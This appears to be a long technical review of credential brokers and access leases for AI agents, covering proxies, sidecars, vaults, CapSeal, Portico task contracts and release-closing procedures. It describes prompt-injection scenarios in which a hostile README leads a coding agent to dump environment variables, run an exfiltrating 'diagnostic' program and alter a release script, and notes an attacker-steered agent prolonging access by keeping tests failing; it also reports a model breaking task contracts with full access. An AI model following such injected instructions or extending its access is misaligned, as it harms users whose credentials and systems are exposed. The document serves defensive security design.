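Programs that use keys on behalf of other programs are much older than AI agents. The SSH agent, which signs login challenges without releasing the user's keys, dates from the 1990s.

Plan 9, a research operating system from Bell Labs, extended this idea to many protocols. In *Security in Plan 9* (2002), Russ Cox and his colleagues describe factotum, a program that holds a user's keys and carries out authentication for everything else the user runs. A mail reader that has to log in to a server asks factotum to start the right protocol. It then carries messages between factotum and the server, without having to understand them, until the login succeeds. The mail reader never sees the key, so a flaw in the mail reader can't expose it. (Factotum did have to hand over the password itself when a service accepted nothing better.)

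Factotum only had to handle the login, because the connection was authenticated after that. A client has to send an API key with every request, so a broker for API keys has to handle every request. This gives the broker more chances to apply rules but also more work.

Secrets managers already offer something similar for encryption and signing. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, cite Vault's Transit feature and cloud key-management services, which use a key for a caller without releasing it. They object that these services assume the calling application is trustworthy, whereas an agent may be following a stranger's instructions.

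### Where the broker sits

Current brokers differ mainly in how much of the request the agent gets to write.

| Design | What the agent sends | What the broker must know about the service |
|---|---|---|
| Egress proxy, on the sandbox's route to the internet | An ordinary request to the service's own address | Its host name and where the credential goes in a request |
| Sidecar, a neighbouring container | An ordinary request to a local address | The same, and which service each local address stands for |
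| Typed executor | The details of one approved kind of action | The exact form of every action it allows |

An egress proxy requires the fewest changes to the agent's software. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes one that the cloud company Vercel runs on the host machine, outside the small virtual machine that contains the agent's code. The host diverts all outgoing connections through the proxy, so code in the sandbox cannot avoid it by ignoring a setting. Most allowed traffic stays encrypted as it passes through, but the proxy has to decrypt a request to add a credential. Vercel therefore creates a certificate authority for each sandbox and makes the sandbox trust it, so that the proxy can pose as the service, decrypt the request, add the credential and encrypt it again for the real service. The proxy does this only for destinations the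 customer has listed, and Vercel discards the authority when the sandbox stops.

The customer can restrict a credential to particular paths, methods, queries or headers. Tuttle gives the example of code that may submit results to one address but not read anything else from the same API. The customer can also change the rules while the sandbox is running. Vercel suggests adding credentials while trusted set-up code fetches a repository, then removing them before untrusted code starts.

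Cloudflare lets customers write the broker's logic themselves. According to its *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026), small programs called outbound handlers run outside the sandbox and can hold secrets that code inside the sandbox never sees. Customers can program any check into a handler, but Cloudflare's short example adds a secret header to every request the sandbox makes to GitHub and forwards it without checking anything else. Vercel's customers can get similar flexibility by forwarding selected requests to their own proxy, along with a token that identifies the sandbox.

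Several other companies have arrived at much the same design. Deno inserts secrets only on requests to approved hosts. E2B does so only on encrypted requests. OpenAI gives code in its hosted sandboxes an environment variable containing a placeholder, which a network proxy replaces. OpenAI's guide for companies recommended keeping credentials out of the agent's context window, but its advice to developers is stricter. It warns that even a secret from a secrets manager is exposed to agent-generated code once it is in the environment, and recommends a broker for access to third-party services. This agreement suggests that the design is practical, but it is little evidence of how well each version resists attack.

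Even with a broker, a sandbox can still contain credentials with limited powers. In one set-up that OpenAI documents, code in the sandbox can read a key that connects the sandbox to OpenAI but cannot authorise any other action. When Vercel's sandboxes run tools for one of Anthropic's managed agents, Vercel avoids this by adding the equivalent key from outside the sandbox.

### Anthropic's vaults

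For tools that Claude reaches through MCP, Anthropic's hosted service stores the user's OAuth tokens in a vault. Claude's call goes to a proxy along with a token for the current session, which the proxy uses to find the right credential and make the call. Anthropic says that even the harness never receives the credential. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, each credential is tied to one server address, which the customer cannot change later. Customers can replace a stored secret but can't read it back, and deleting it also removes it from sessions already running.

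Command-line tools expect a key in an environment variable, so Anthropic puts a placeholder there instead. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* explains that the customer registers the key, the variable name and the domains that may receive the key. The sandbox gets only the placeholder, and the real key is added to the request at the network boundary. This works for most command-line tools that send their key in a web request.

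Anthropic's method for Git is harder to assess. The service uses a repository's access token to copy the repository into the sandbox, then wires the token into Git's settings for the remote copy so that later pushes and pulls work. Anthropic says the agent never handles the token and the sandbox cannot reach it. That is true if the settings point to a proxy that adds the token. But Git users often put a token in the remote address, where one command would display it, and Anthropic's post doesn't say which method it uses.

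The vaults also rely on Anthropic's customers to control who can use them. Anyone with an API key for a workspace can attach any of its vaults to a new session. They can't read Alice's Slack token, but they could start an agent that uses it.

### A sidecar for a healthcare company's agents

*Caging the Agents* gives a practical reason to use a broker. Its author, Saikat Maiti, is an executive at the healthcare technology company Commure and designed security for a fleet of nine agents. The audit mentioned earlier, on 11 March 2026, produced four serious findings. One machine's shell start-up file exported twelve credentials, including a GitHub token and a key for the company's AI models, and a second machine's exported a model key. On two machines, any local user could read configuration files full of credentials.

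The audit agent also fixed all four the same day, by deleting the exports and restricting the files to their owner. These repairs shut out other users of the machine, but the agent that works there is usually the owner, so its code could still read any credentials left in those files. The description of the clean-up mentions saving backups of the start-up files but not replacing the exposed keys. Several less serious findings, about credentials in workspace files, remained open. The audit agent needed login access to all nine machines to do this work.

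*Caging the Agents* proposes to remove the whole class of problem with a sidecar, a container that runs beside the agent's container and holds every credential. The agent sends its requests to a local port, and the sidecar adds the right credential to each one. The sidecar also limits how often the agent can call, where its requests can go and how large they can be.

Unlike with Vercel's proxy, an agent's internet traffic doesn't automatically pass through a sidecar at a local address, so Maiti adds network rules that limit each agent to a list of approved destinations. An attacker who takes over the agent can use the sidecar but doesn't get the keys.

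Maiti's abstract describes this architecture as deployed, but the details suggest that the sidecar had not yet been deployed. In the newest machine image, from March 2026, credentials were in files that only their owner could read, and the sidecar is listed under the "current migration target". The audit is therefore good evidence that credentials end up scattered around agents' machines, but Maiti has no results on how the sidecar performs.

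### CapSeal, a broker that writes the request

An agent behind an egress proxy or a sidecar still composes its own requests, and the broker allows or blocks them. CapSeal, a research prototype that Jin and colleagues published in April 2026, gives the agent less freedom. The agent asks for a particular kind of action, and the broker constructs the request and carries it out.

The agent's software first opens a session over a local socket, and the broker gets the identity of the calling process from the operating system. The software then requests a capability, such as permission to use the key named OPENAI_API_KEY for POST requests to one path on one host, with a body that fits a stated schema (a description of the fields a request may contain). Depending on its policy, the broker grants the capability, refuses it or requires extra approval.

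If the policy allows the request, the agent receives a handle. Like the capability that Hardy wanted to give the Tymshare compiler, the handle names a resource and carries permission to use it, but it works only within the session that requested it, and it expires and has a limited number of uses. Each use must include a rising sequence number, a value that has not appeared before and a recent timestamp, so an attacker cannot record a message and send it again.

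For a web request, the broker checks the method, host, path, size and headers. It rejects any authorisation header from the agent, adds the real key and removes credentials from the reply. A request that doesn't fit the schema fails before the broker uses the key.

CapSeal treats SSH more strictly. Jin and colleagues decided against forwarding an SSH agent because the ability to request signatures is powerful and hard to limit. Instead, CapSeal's broker runs the remote command itself and limits how much output it returns. The capability fixes the host, the user, the beginning of the command and the number of arguments. It also includes the server's public key, so an impostor with the same name fails the check. Developers who rely on SSH forwarding would have to change how they work.

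Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baselines, B1 and B2, that gave the agent the key directly. For both web requests and SSH, they tested a legitimate task, a prompt asking the agent to reveal the key, and a prompt asking it to use the key somewhere unauthorised. Judging from the confidence intervals, they ran about 100 trials of each legitimate task and each attempt at unauthorised use.

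| Outcome | B1 and B2 | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Key leaked, web requests | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Key leaked, SSH | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unauthorised use, web requests and SSH | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Legitimate task completed, web requests and SSH | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Only the first row shows a difference. Every attempt to extract the key through the web-request tests succeeded when the key was in the agent's environment, and none succeeded with CapSeal. This gap is weak evidence of how often agents leak keys in practice, because Jin and colleagues used fixed prompts and scripts to produce the leak. Anthropic's phishing test is better evidence of that. CapSeal's design also nearly guarantees its zero, though the test gives some reassurance that the key didn't escape in a reply or an error message.

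The SSH leakage test can't show a benefit because the baselines leaked nothing either. CapSeal's detailed rules are meant to prevent unauthorised use, but no system allowed any, including the two without a broker. CapSeal may well be better at stopping it, though these results can't show that.

CapSeal added little delay, with a median of 0.149 milliseconds for a web request and 0.208 milliseconds for an SSH command over 500 trials of each. Two other protective designs, which Jin and colleagues rebuilt from public descriptions, added between 0.232 and 0.951 milliseconds. All trials used servers on the local machine, and the SSH figures exclude login time. A model call takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds according to *Caging the Agents*, so a broker on the same machine is unlikely to account for much of a user's wait.

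### The Corvic evaluation

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested Corvic Security Vault, a broker already in commercial use. All five work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault, and they tested it in their own account. The agent's code gets a list of connector names, and the vault adds the credential to requests sent to the connector's registered host.

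Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments on 27 September 2026, the first with a connector to FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the second with a connector to GitHub. Their code ran inside the sandbox and looked for credentials in environment variables, in twelve common file locations and in the headers of its own outgoing requests. It also tried the addresses where cloud machines obtain temporary credentials. To see whether the vault would attach a credential where it shouldn't, the code sent requests to unrelated APIs and to services that repeat whatever they receive. They had written down in advance which result would count as secure for each probe.

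All 16 probes gave that result. Five tested whether the vault limited credentials to the right host, one confirmed that an authorised request worked, and the other ten covered five more areas, with two probes each. The GitHub request succeeded although the code had supplied no credential. None of the 20 environment variables contained anything that looked like a credential, the echo services returned none, and the cloud addresses did not respond.

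The FRED connector, however, did not work. FRED requires its key in the request URL, but Corvic's staff had configured the vault to send it in a header, so FRED rejected the request. Kenney and colleagues report the failure and classify it as a configuration fault rather than a security fault.

The first experiment is a little less convincing because nobody had shown that the vault could successfully send the FRED key anywhere. The echo services may have returned no key because the vault correctly withheld it, or because the vault couldn't send it at all. The GitHub experiment is stronger evidence because the same connector worked at the right host and sent nothing to the wrong ones.

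Kenney and colleagues ran sixteen probes on their own product. As they acknowledge, such tests can show that it works as intended under ordinary conditions, and they call for independent penetration testing. They did not try redirects, domain-name tricks or a hostile server at an approved address, which are among the ways an attacker might get a broker to send a credential to the wrong place. They also note that a valid token with write permission keeps that permission when stored in a vault.

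### Hartman's draft standard

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) proposes a common architecture. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit, and the IETF has not endorsed it. Hartman, of the security training organisation SANS, posted it on 29 March 2026 and had not revised it by late August. It was due to expire on 30 September.

His main contribution is to split the broker in two. An agent sends a signed request stating the service, the action, the resource, how long it needs access and why. A policy decision point checks the request against its rules and the agent's usual behaviour, but has no access to credentials. If it approves the request, it sends a signed decision to a credential delivery point, which can open the vault but may not make policy decisions. An attacker who takes over the policy decision point can approve requests but can't read the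 stored credentials.

Hartman forbids the policy decision point from considering the agent's stated reason, because a compromised agent would write a persuasive one. The reason is still logged for investigators. Low-risk requests get automatic approval, moderately risky ones go to a person, and the most dangerous also require that person to use a physical security key or something similar. If the log is unavailable, the broker issues no credentials.

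Hartman describes three ways to give an agent access. A proxy gateway can add the credential to each request, so the agent never receives it. The broker can also use its long-lived credential to obtain a short-lived token and give that to the agent, which calls the service directly. For older services that support neither short-lived tokens nor a gateway, the broker can give the agent the real key and schedule its cancellation, but Hartman discourages this.

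Hartman recommends the short-lived token as the normal method. The agent does hold a real credential under this method, despite the draft's claim that it "never holds real credentials", and Hartman lists this among the method's weaknesses. Most CB4A agents would be in much the same position as the agent with short-lived tokens in the previous section. Hartman relies on DPoP to make a stolen token useless, but acknowledges that a thief who also takes the private key defeats it. He keeps the gateway for services that can't check DPoP proofs, since the gateway can check the proof itself before adding the credential.

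The draft is more persuasive on how to stop an agent from going around the broker. Hartman draws on experience with products that control employees' access to cloud services, where blocking every other route has worked better than software that asks users to cooperate. The agent should have no network path to the vault, and the network should block direct connections to services behind the broker. Administrators should also check each service's logs for requests missing from the broker's records. Blocking direct connections fits the gateway well but is awkward for the recommended method, in which the agent calls the service itself.

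Hartman reports no implementation or tests. He opens with the example of LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for many AI providers. In March 2026, attackers tampered with its software packages to steal credentials. Hartman uses the attack to show the danger of keeping many long-lived keys in one place, a danger that also applies to brokers.

### The coding agent behind a broker

Suppose the developer's organisation puts an egress proxy around the coding agent's sandbox and takes away the sandbox's SPIRE identity. The harness, which holds the model-provider key, stays outside the sandbox. The sandbox gets a placeholder for the staging token, and the proxy substitutes the real token only on requests to the staging host. The proxy also adds the code-host token when Git pushes to this one repository. To open a pull request, the agent passes a branch name, title and description to a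 typed executor, which fills in the repository and the token.

If the agent follows the hostile README and lists its environment variables, the list now contains only a placeholder and some ordinary settings. The "diagnostic" program finds no tokens on the disk and has no SPIRE certificate to request. If it sends the placeholder to the attacker's server, the proxy either leaves the placeholder unchanged or blocks the connection. With short-lived tokens, the organisation had to either give the sandbox an identity that a thief could copy or leave the tests unable to log in. The proxy avoids both problems because it recognises the sandbox by its connection, which a thief can't copy to another machine.

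While the diagnostic program is running, it can still send requests through the proxy, so it could delete the staging service's test data or push unwanted branches to the repository. Stopping the sandbox ends that access, whereas a thief with a copied token could keep using it until it expired.

Instructions in the other README lead the agent to add a line to the release script. The agent pushes the change and asks the executor, in the approved form, to open a pull request. The executor adds the token and opens the pull request. Its schema can require a title and a description, but checking the request against that schema can't show whether the new line is malicious.

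## The case for leases that end with the subtask

The broker in the coding example applies the same rules from the agent's first command to its last. The proxy would add the staging token to a request made while the agent was still reading the README, before it ran the tests that need the token, and would keep adding it after those tests had passed.

Some designers would end each piece of access when the step that needed it ends. They argue that the access is unnecessary after that, whoever holds the credential. A thief can copy a leftover token if the agent holds it, and even if a broker holds it instead, an attacker can still persuade the agent to use it. A short expiry time is only a rough substitute because it isn't tied to when the step finishes. A fifteen-minute token outlasts a two-minute test run by thirteen minutes and expires before a twenty-minute one is done.

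### Leases, forwarders and macaroons

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed leases to stop workstations from using outdated copies of files, a problem that involved no attacker. The workstations kept copies of files from a central server, and a copy became out of date whenever somebody changed the original. A lease gave a workstation "specified rights over property for a limited period of time", ten seconds in the main example. During that time, the workstation could use its copy without checking with the server, and the server needed the workstation's approval before changing the file. If the workstation crashed, the server waited for the lease to run out before making the change.

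Leases suit credentials for the same reason: access ends on time even if nobody can reach the holder. The price is that a holder who still needs access has to keep renewing it. If N workstations each read a file R times a second, and a lease lasts t seconds once it arrives, the server handles this many renewal messages a second:

renewal messages = 2NR ÷ (1 + Rt)

Gray and Cheriton measured R at 0.864, so with a ten-second lease the server handled about a tenth as many of these messages as it would if workstations checked before every read. Total traffic was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never ended, so they saw little reason to make leases longer.

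When leases were used for cached files, workstations could be trusted to stop using a copy when its lease ran out, but an agent's code can't be trusted to do the same with a credential. The service or the broker therefore has to check the lease on every request.

Capability systems control access with unforgeable references, like the one Hardy wanted to give the compiler. In 1974 David Redell described a way to end that access on demand rather than at a set time. The borrower gets a reference to a forwarder, an object that passes requests on to the real one. The owner can disable the forwarder at any moment, which makes every reference to it useless, including copies the borrower has passed to others. A broker's placeholder can work in much the same way, provided the broker will stop honouring it.

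Macaroons, the token format mentioned earlier whose holders can add restrictions but not remove them, solve a different problem. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, wanted people to be able to share limited access to cloud services without asking the service for a new token each time. A macaroon carries a list of conditions, called caveats, and a signature made with HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a code that nobody can produce without the key. Each signature serves as the key for the next:

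signature₀ = HMAC(service's secret key, token's identifier)

signatureₙ = HMAC(signatureₙ₋₁, caveatₙ)

The token contains only the latest signature. Its holder can use that signature to add another caveat, but can't recover the previous signature from it, and so can't remove a caveat. The service has the secret key, so it can recompute the whole chain of signatures and check every caveat.

A trusted harness could therefore take a macaroon for the code host that lasts a day, add caveats limiting it to one branch and ten minutes, and pass only the narrower version to the sandbox, all without contacting the code host. In the OAuth version that Madden (2024) describes, the earliest expiry time on the token applies, so adding a later one has no effect. Macaroons work only where the service accepts them, and Madden lists the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use them. The ten-minute limit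 is still a guess about how long the step will take. A caveat can instead require fresh confirmation from another service, which could refuse once the step was over, but somebody would have to build that service.

### Portico's task contract

*Lingering Authority*, by Igor Santos-Grueiro of the International University of La Rioja, applies these ideas to coding agents. He uses "lingering authority" to mean temporary access that outlasts the reason for it. He built Portico, a reference monitor that every tool call must pass through and that can refuse the call. Portico controls calls that read and write files, run commands, change Git repositories or contact the network. It doesn't manage credentials, but a broker could apply the same rules to decide when to attach one.

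Somebody first writes a task contract that lists what the agent may use from the start (the initial envelope), what else it may ask for, which events end that extra access, and what is always forbidden. Portico also needs a catalogue that translates each tool call into a resource and an effect, because one tool, such as a command shell, can do many things. If Portico can't classify a command, it refuses the command or requires explicit approval.

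The agent gets access beyond the initial envelope in three steps.

1. **Request.** The agent names the resource it wants and what it wants to do with it. This can select a rule that is already in the contract but can't create one, and the agent's reasons carry no weight.
2. **Grant.** If a rule matches, Portico creates a handle, an opaque reference such as g0001:r1, and offers it to the model on the next turn. Nothing has yet been read or changed.
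3. **Invoke.** The agent calls a tool with the handle. Portico checks that the handle is live and covers this task, resource and effect, and then lets the call go ahead.

Each handle belongs to an epoch, the period when its grant is open. When the grant closes, Portico stops offering the handle and refuses any attempt to use it. A later grant for the same file produces a new handle, so the old one never becomes valid again.

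Portico closes a grant only after a trusted event, such as a passing test that Portico itself launched, a phase change reported by the software that manages the task, or an authenticated instruction from a person. If the model writes that it has finished the subgoal, Portico only logs the statement. Reopening a closed grant also requires a new trusted event, such as a person's approval, so the model can't do it by asking again.

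These rules prevent an agent from gaining more access through persuasion, but an agent under an attacker's influence could still prolong the access it has. If a grant ends when the tests pass, the agent can keep them failing. The contract can name other events that end the grant, such as the end of the phase, and a time limit would be a sensible addition.

### One task from start to finish

In Santos-Grueiro's main example, an agent has to add an optional timeout setting to src/api.py and pass it through to src/serialization.py. The repository also contains packaging notes as a lure, though the task doesn't need them.

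| What happens | What Portico does |
|---|---|
| The task starts | Offers the API file, its test file and the command that runs the test |
| The agent tries to read the packaging notes | Refuses, because the contract forbids it |
| The agent requests access to the serialization file | Grants it and offers new handles on the next turn |
| The agent reads and edits the file | Allows both, because the handles are live |
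| The tests pass | Closes the grant and offers only the original access |
| The agent tries an old handle | Refuses, because the handle is stale |
| The agent tries the packaging notes again | Refuses, as before |

Portico can make the serialization file available for only the middle of the task, whereas a fixed list of permitted files would have to include it throughout or leave it out.

Santos-Grueiro calls the rule that applies after closure "no stale use". Let Vₜ be the set of things the agent can actually do on turn t, let α be one temporary permission, and let c be the first turn after Portico processes the event that closes α's grant. Then:

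α ∉ Vₜ for every turn t ≥ c

Once the grant closes, Portico no longer offers the permission, and it rejects any attempt to use the old handle before the attempt has any effect. The symbol α stands for one permission under one grant. The agent can edit the same file again only under a new grant, which has a different α.

The guarantee holds only for calls that go through Portico. Even for those calls, a write that Portico has already approved might still be under way when the closing event arrives. Portico avoids this in the experiments by handling one request at a time. A system that runs calls in parallel would have to check the handle again immediately before each effect.

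Closing a grant also leaves whatever the model has read in its context. If the serialization file had contained an API key, the key would still be there after closure, and it would still work. Portico can close its own handles reliably because they don't work anywhere else. A subtask lease therefore works best when a broker holds the credential. If the agent holds it, the lease ends only when the issuer cancels the credential, as Vault can do with the database logins it creates.

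### What the experiments found

Santos-Grueiro measured what closure adds by comparing Portico with a version that issued the same grants on the same turns but never closed them. He also ran agents with a static allowlist, which gave every task the same tools and basic path restrictions. Most runs used Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open-weight coding model.

| Measure | Portico | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
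| Attempts to reread a file after closure that were refused | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 without closure |
| Forbidden writes carried out with an old handle | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 without closure |
| Runs completed in Suite B, a set of 37 coding tasks | 161 of 185 | 180 of 185 with a static allowlist |
| Supplementary tests on real repositories completed | 31 of 42 | 42 of 42 without closure |

In the rereading test, both versions completed the task in all ten runs. They made the same decisions until the grant closed and differed only in what happened afterwards. The six write tests replayed fixed sequences of actions without a model. Santos-Grueiro then repeated the pattern with scripted agents, and with a live model that received a hostile instruction to reuse its old access. These tests covered file writes, changes to Git data and attempts to contact stand-ins for outside hosts. The result was again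 0 of 6 against 6 of 6 each time.

The design should produce such clean splits, since one system closes grants and the other doesn't. The tests are good evidence that Portico's closure works as intended. But they don't measure how often an agent would try to use old access without being steered into it, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't present them as estimates of how often attacks would succeed.

He checked behaviour after closure, including the stale writes, against separate files that defined forbidden actions and that Portico never read. The main violation rates are less independent. In Suite A, which surrounds the agent with tempting resources it shouldn't touch, Portico recorded no violations in 85 runs, while the static allowlist had a violation rate of 82%. But the same contract defined what Portico blocked and what the scorer counted as a violation. The result shows that Portico enforced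 its contracts, but if a contract had mistakenly allowed a dangerous action, Portico would have permitted it and the scorer would not have counted it.

Another comparison tested whether hiding the permissions Portico would refuse makes a difference. A version that displayed a broad range of options but enforced the same rules also allowed no forbidden actions. Agents using that version made more blocked attempts than agents using Portico in one set of 20 runs (84 against 67), but fewer in a separate set of eight tasks (39 against 48). The security evidently comes from refusing the call, and hiding the option may or may not save the agent wasted effort.

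Santos-Grueiro also ran three short tasks with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. No model broke the contract under Portico, but GPT-5.5 broke it in two of the three tasks when it had full access. The version without closure also had no violations, so this small test supports limiting access to what the task needs but gives no evidence for closing that access when the subtask ends.

### Work lost to early closure

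Agents completed 87% of Suite B runs under Portico and 97% with the static allowlist. The allowlist's advantage is slightly smaller than it looks, because its agents stayed within the contract in only 92% of runs, while Portico's always did. Agents clearly need some way to request more access, since they completed only 21% of runs when Santos-Grueiro removed that option and left them with their initial envelope.

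Closure alone does not explain the Suite B gap. Santos-Grueiro attributes 30 of the failed runs in the main experiments to overcautious blocking around hostile text, 20 to grants that were too narrow, 15 to agents having no way to ask for what they needed and 15 to model instability.

The supplementary tests on real repositories better isolate how closing grants affects task completion, because the comparison system kept its grants open. It completed all 42 combinations of contract and model set-up, and Portico completed 31. Some contracts closed access too early or provided no trusted way to reopen it, and sometimes the agent failed to ask for a new grant. On the main set of 14 real-repository tasks, every system, including those that gave the agent full access, finished every task without a violation. Those tasks show that Portico can work with ordinary Python projects, but they were too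 easy to show any benefit from it.

Much depends on whether the contract is written correctly. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately altered one, omitting a necessary grant blocked legitimate work, and adding a wrong grant led to the expected violation. Eight templates reproduced the structure of 35 of the 36 contracts he had set aside for testing, which suggests that people wouldn't have to write each one from scratch. He did not measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one.

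### Other ways to narrow a lease

A passing test is a natural end for a coding step, but other designs tie access to different things. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) ties access to a single approved action. The system is for agents that change cloud infrastructure, where one mistaken command can delete a database.

In their example, an agent proposes to open port 443 on a firewall to a particular range of addresses. A separate approval service checks the proposal and signs a certificate containing the exact operation, target and settings. When the agent asks for the change, the broker checks that the request matches the certificate, that nobody has used the certificate before, and that the firewall's surroundings haven't changed too much since the approval. The broker creates a short-lived credential only after these checks pass, then makes the change and records the result.

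An administrator can cancel every outstanding certificate at once by advancing a shared counter, since the broker accepts only certificates that carry the current number. In He and Yu's prototype, each copy of the broker checks the counter every five seconds, so it might still accept a cancelled certificate for a few seconds. If it can't reach the counter, it soon refuses everything.

The single-use certificate produces a credential that can be reused until it expires, after 60 seconds on Kubernetes or fifteen minutes on AWS. The agent isn't supposed to receive this credential, and He and Yu rely on AWS's own restrictions to limit what a thief could do with a leaked one. The scheme also depends on the cloud platform refusing all changes except those made by the broker or through a separate emergency route for humans. Approving each action separately seems reasonable for a few serious changes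 a day, such as deploying a release. It would work poorly for a coding agent's search for a bug, which may take hundreds of small actions that nobody could list in advance.

*The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's August 2026 design from Cloudflare, proposes removing access based on what the agent reads. An agent that can read a company's accounts and also contact outside websites can leak the accounts, even if the task needs both abilities. The design's "Trust Ratchet" removes the agent's ability to contact outside websites before it receives the account data.

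Suppose a finance agent collects a report from a payment processor, compares it with the company's ledgers and posts a summary to an internal channel. When the agent asks to read a ledger, the system withholds the reply until it has removed the agent's access to the processor and to an outside support service, and every component that enforces the rules has confirmed the change. The agent can still post its summary, but it can't regain the removed access during this task. A person or a trusted system would have to authorise a new task.

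The rule of thumb David C passed on would reduce an agent's privileges after it reads something untrustworthy. Silverlock mostly reduces them after the agent reads something confidential, though a task whose starting material nobody has classified also begins with restricted access or doesn't begin at all. His approach can stop some misuse Portico would allow, because it can withdraw access the task still needs in principle. For the same reason, it can easily break a task that does things in an unexpected order. A finance agent that opened the ledger first, for example, could no longer fetch the processor's report. Silverlock expects broad rules to block harmless work and proposes logging those refusals to improve the rules for later tasks. He describes an architecture but reports no tests of it.

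*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes leases that can end when a person takes over from an agent that edits and simulates engineering designs. A lease names the agent, the task, the objects it may work on, the operations it may perform, an expiry time and the conditions under which a person should step in, such as repeated failed attempts or an irreversible change. Once a person takes over, the agent must lose its permission to write. Otherwise both could change the same design at once, and the agent might undo the person's correction. The lease also ends if the task changes, the agent switches to a different object or somebody withdraws an approval.

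Wang and colleagues also consider work that outlasts its lease. Stopping a long engineering simulation when its lease expires could waste everything it has done, so they would let a harmless simulation finish but isolate the result until the system has checked it against the current engineering design and rules. A running simulation doesn't by itself justify renewing the lease, because the design it is based on may have changed. Their prototypes test parts of this approach, including some cases of expired leases, but they had not connected their proposed system to a company's identity and access system.

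### The coding agent with subtask leases

Suppose the developer's organisation adds a task contract to the broker in the coding example. Trusted set-up code downloads the repository before the agent starts. The harness launches the tests itself and reports the results to the broker, which opens and closes each lease.

| Credential | Lease opens when | Lease closes when |
|---|---|---|
| Model-provider key | The task starts | The task ends |
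| Staging API token | The harness launches the staging tests | The tests finish, or after fifteen minutes |
| Code-host token | The staging tests pass | The pull request is open, or after ten minutes |

A subtask lease wouldn't help with the model-provider key, because the harness needs it throughout. The other two credentials are unavailable while the agent looks for the bug, which is also when it reads the hostile README. If the agent runs the "diagnostic" program then, the broker refuses the program's requests, so the program can't delete the staging service's test data or push branches.

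However, if the program keeps running in the background until the tests start, the broker will accept its requests as well as those from the tests, because both come from the same sandbox. The harness can prevent this by running the tests in a fresh sandbox that contains the agent's changes but no programs still running from the old one. Malicious code in those changes or in the dependency would still run during the tests and could use the staging token until the lease ended.

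If the contract lets the agent edit only the package's source code and tests, the monitor also blocks the agent from following the README's instruction to add a line to the release script. The sandbox has to make the script read-only too, because a command that the agent runs could otherwise edit it without a separate tool call. This protection comes from the contract's list of files, so it would be the same if the leases never ended. It would be lost if the bug were in the release script, because the agent would then need permission to edit it.

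The colleague who reviews the pull request may later ask for a correction. By then the code-host lease has closed, so the agent can write the correction but can't push it unless the contract already allows the colleague's authenticated review to open a new lease for the same branch.

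## The case for closing access before an agent's work is accepted

The lease rules in the coding example determine when each credential's lease closes, but they don't stop a colleague from merging the change while a lease is open. This could easily happen during a correction, when the broker has reopened the code-host lease so the agent can push. A second reviewer might see that the earlier tests passed and merge the pull request.

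Promoting an agent's output, for example by merging it, means moving it from an isolated workspace to a place that other people or systems trust. Other developers build on merged commits, strangers install published packages, and running services follow deployed configurations. Closure happens when a lease has ended and the service or broker refuses any further use of it. If closure comes before promotion, the agent loses the access it used to produce the work before anyone accepts that work.

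### What can go wrong while a lease is open

A reviewer approves the code as it stands at the time. If a process in the agent's sandbox can still push to the branch, it can add a commit between the approval and the merge. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories about agent products that went beyond what their users had approved. In one case, a user approved running a script, and the product ran it after its contents had changed. In another, the user approved a plugin at a particular commit, but the product used the newest commit on a branch with the same name.

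The output may also contain the credential. Tests often save a service's replies so they can run later without the service, and a saved exchange can include the token. An agent following injected instructions might hide secrets in issues, comments or pull requests, according to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026). The output may also depend on the credential. Code that works only because the staging token was in the environment will fail once the token expires, and it is better to discover this in testing than after release.

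Accepting the agent's work can also give its code credentials that the agent never had. For example, a package's release script runs on the build system, which is allowed to publish the package. The code gains this access no matter when the agent's leases close, but if a lease is still open, an attacker can use the old and new access together. The agent might write a release script that reads its settings from another branch, and the reviewer might find nothing harmful there. If the agent's token still works after the merge, a process in the sandbox can change those settings, and the build system will act on them.

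*Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, calls the general problem "ghost execution". It is much the same as the "lingering authority" that Portico was built to end. After a task ends, the token is still valid and the policy check still passes, because none of the components that enforce the policy tracks whether the task is over.

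### A closing sequence

The steps below come from different sources, except for a few that follow from the risks above. None of those sources sets out the whole sequence, and it is not an established standard.

1. Fix the output by its digest, a short fingerprint that changes if the output changes. A trusted program copies the output to storage that the sandbox can't write to, then computes the digest from the copy.
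2. Stop every process in the sandbox, including any that the agent left running in the background.
3. Revoke the leases, along with anything the agent could use to get new ones.
4. Wait for requests already under way to finish, or cancel them.
5. Send a harmless request with the old credential and check that the service refuses it.
6. Scan the output for secrets.
7. Build and test the output in a clean environment that has never had the lease.
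8. Approve that digest and no other.
9. Let a trusted publisher release the approved output with its own credential.

For source code, the commit ID can serve as the digest. Git computes it from the files and the IDs of earlier commits, so it covers the project's history. The scan has to cover that history too, because a key that the agent committed and later deleted is still in the earlier commit. OpenAI also advises developers not to embed keys in container images or logs, so the scan should include those if they are part of the release. Removing a secret that the scan finds changes the digest, so the output needs testing again.

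The sequence waits for outstanding requests because revoking a permission doesn't stop work already under way. Bucci and colleagues describe the race between using a permission and revoking it as unavoidable.

A refusal in the fifth step can be misleading because the service might be down or the credential might never have worked, which was the problem with the FRED connector in the Corvic tests. The trusted program should therefore check that the old credential worked before access was closed and that a current one still works afterwards.

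An approval that doesn't name the digest could be attached to something else. Bucci and colleagues describe a system that signed a permission and the request to use it as separate documents. An attacker attached a different request to a valid set of permissions, and the fix was to cover both documents with one signature.

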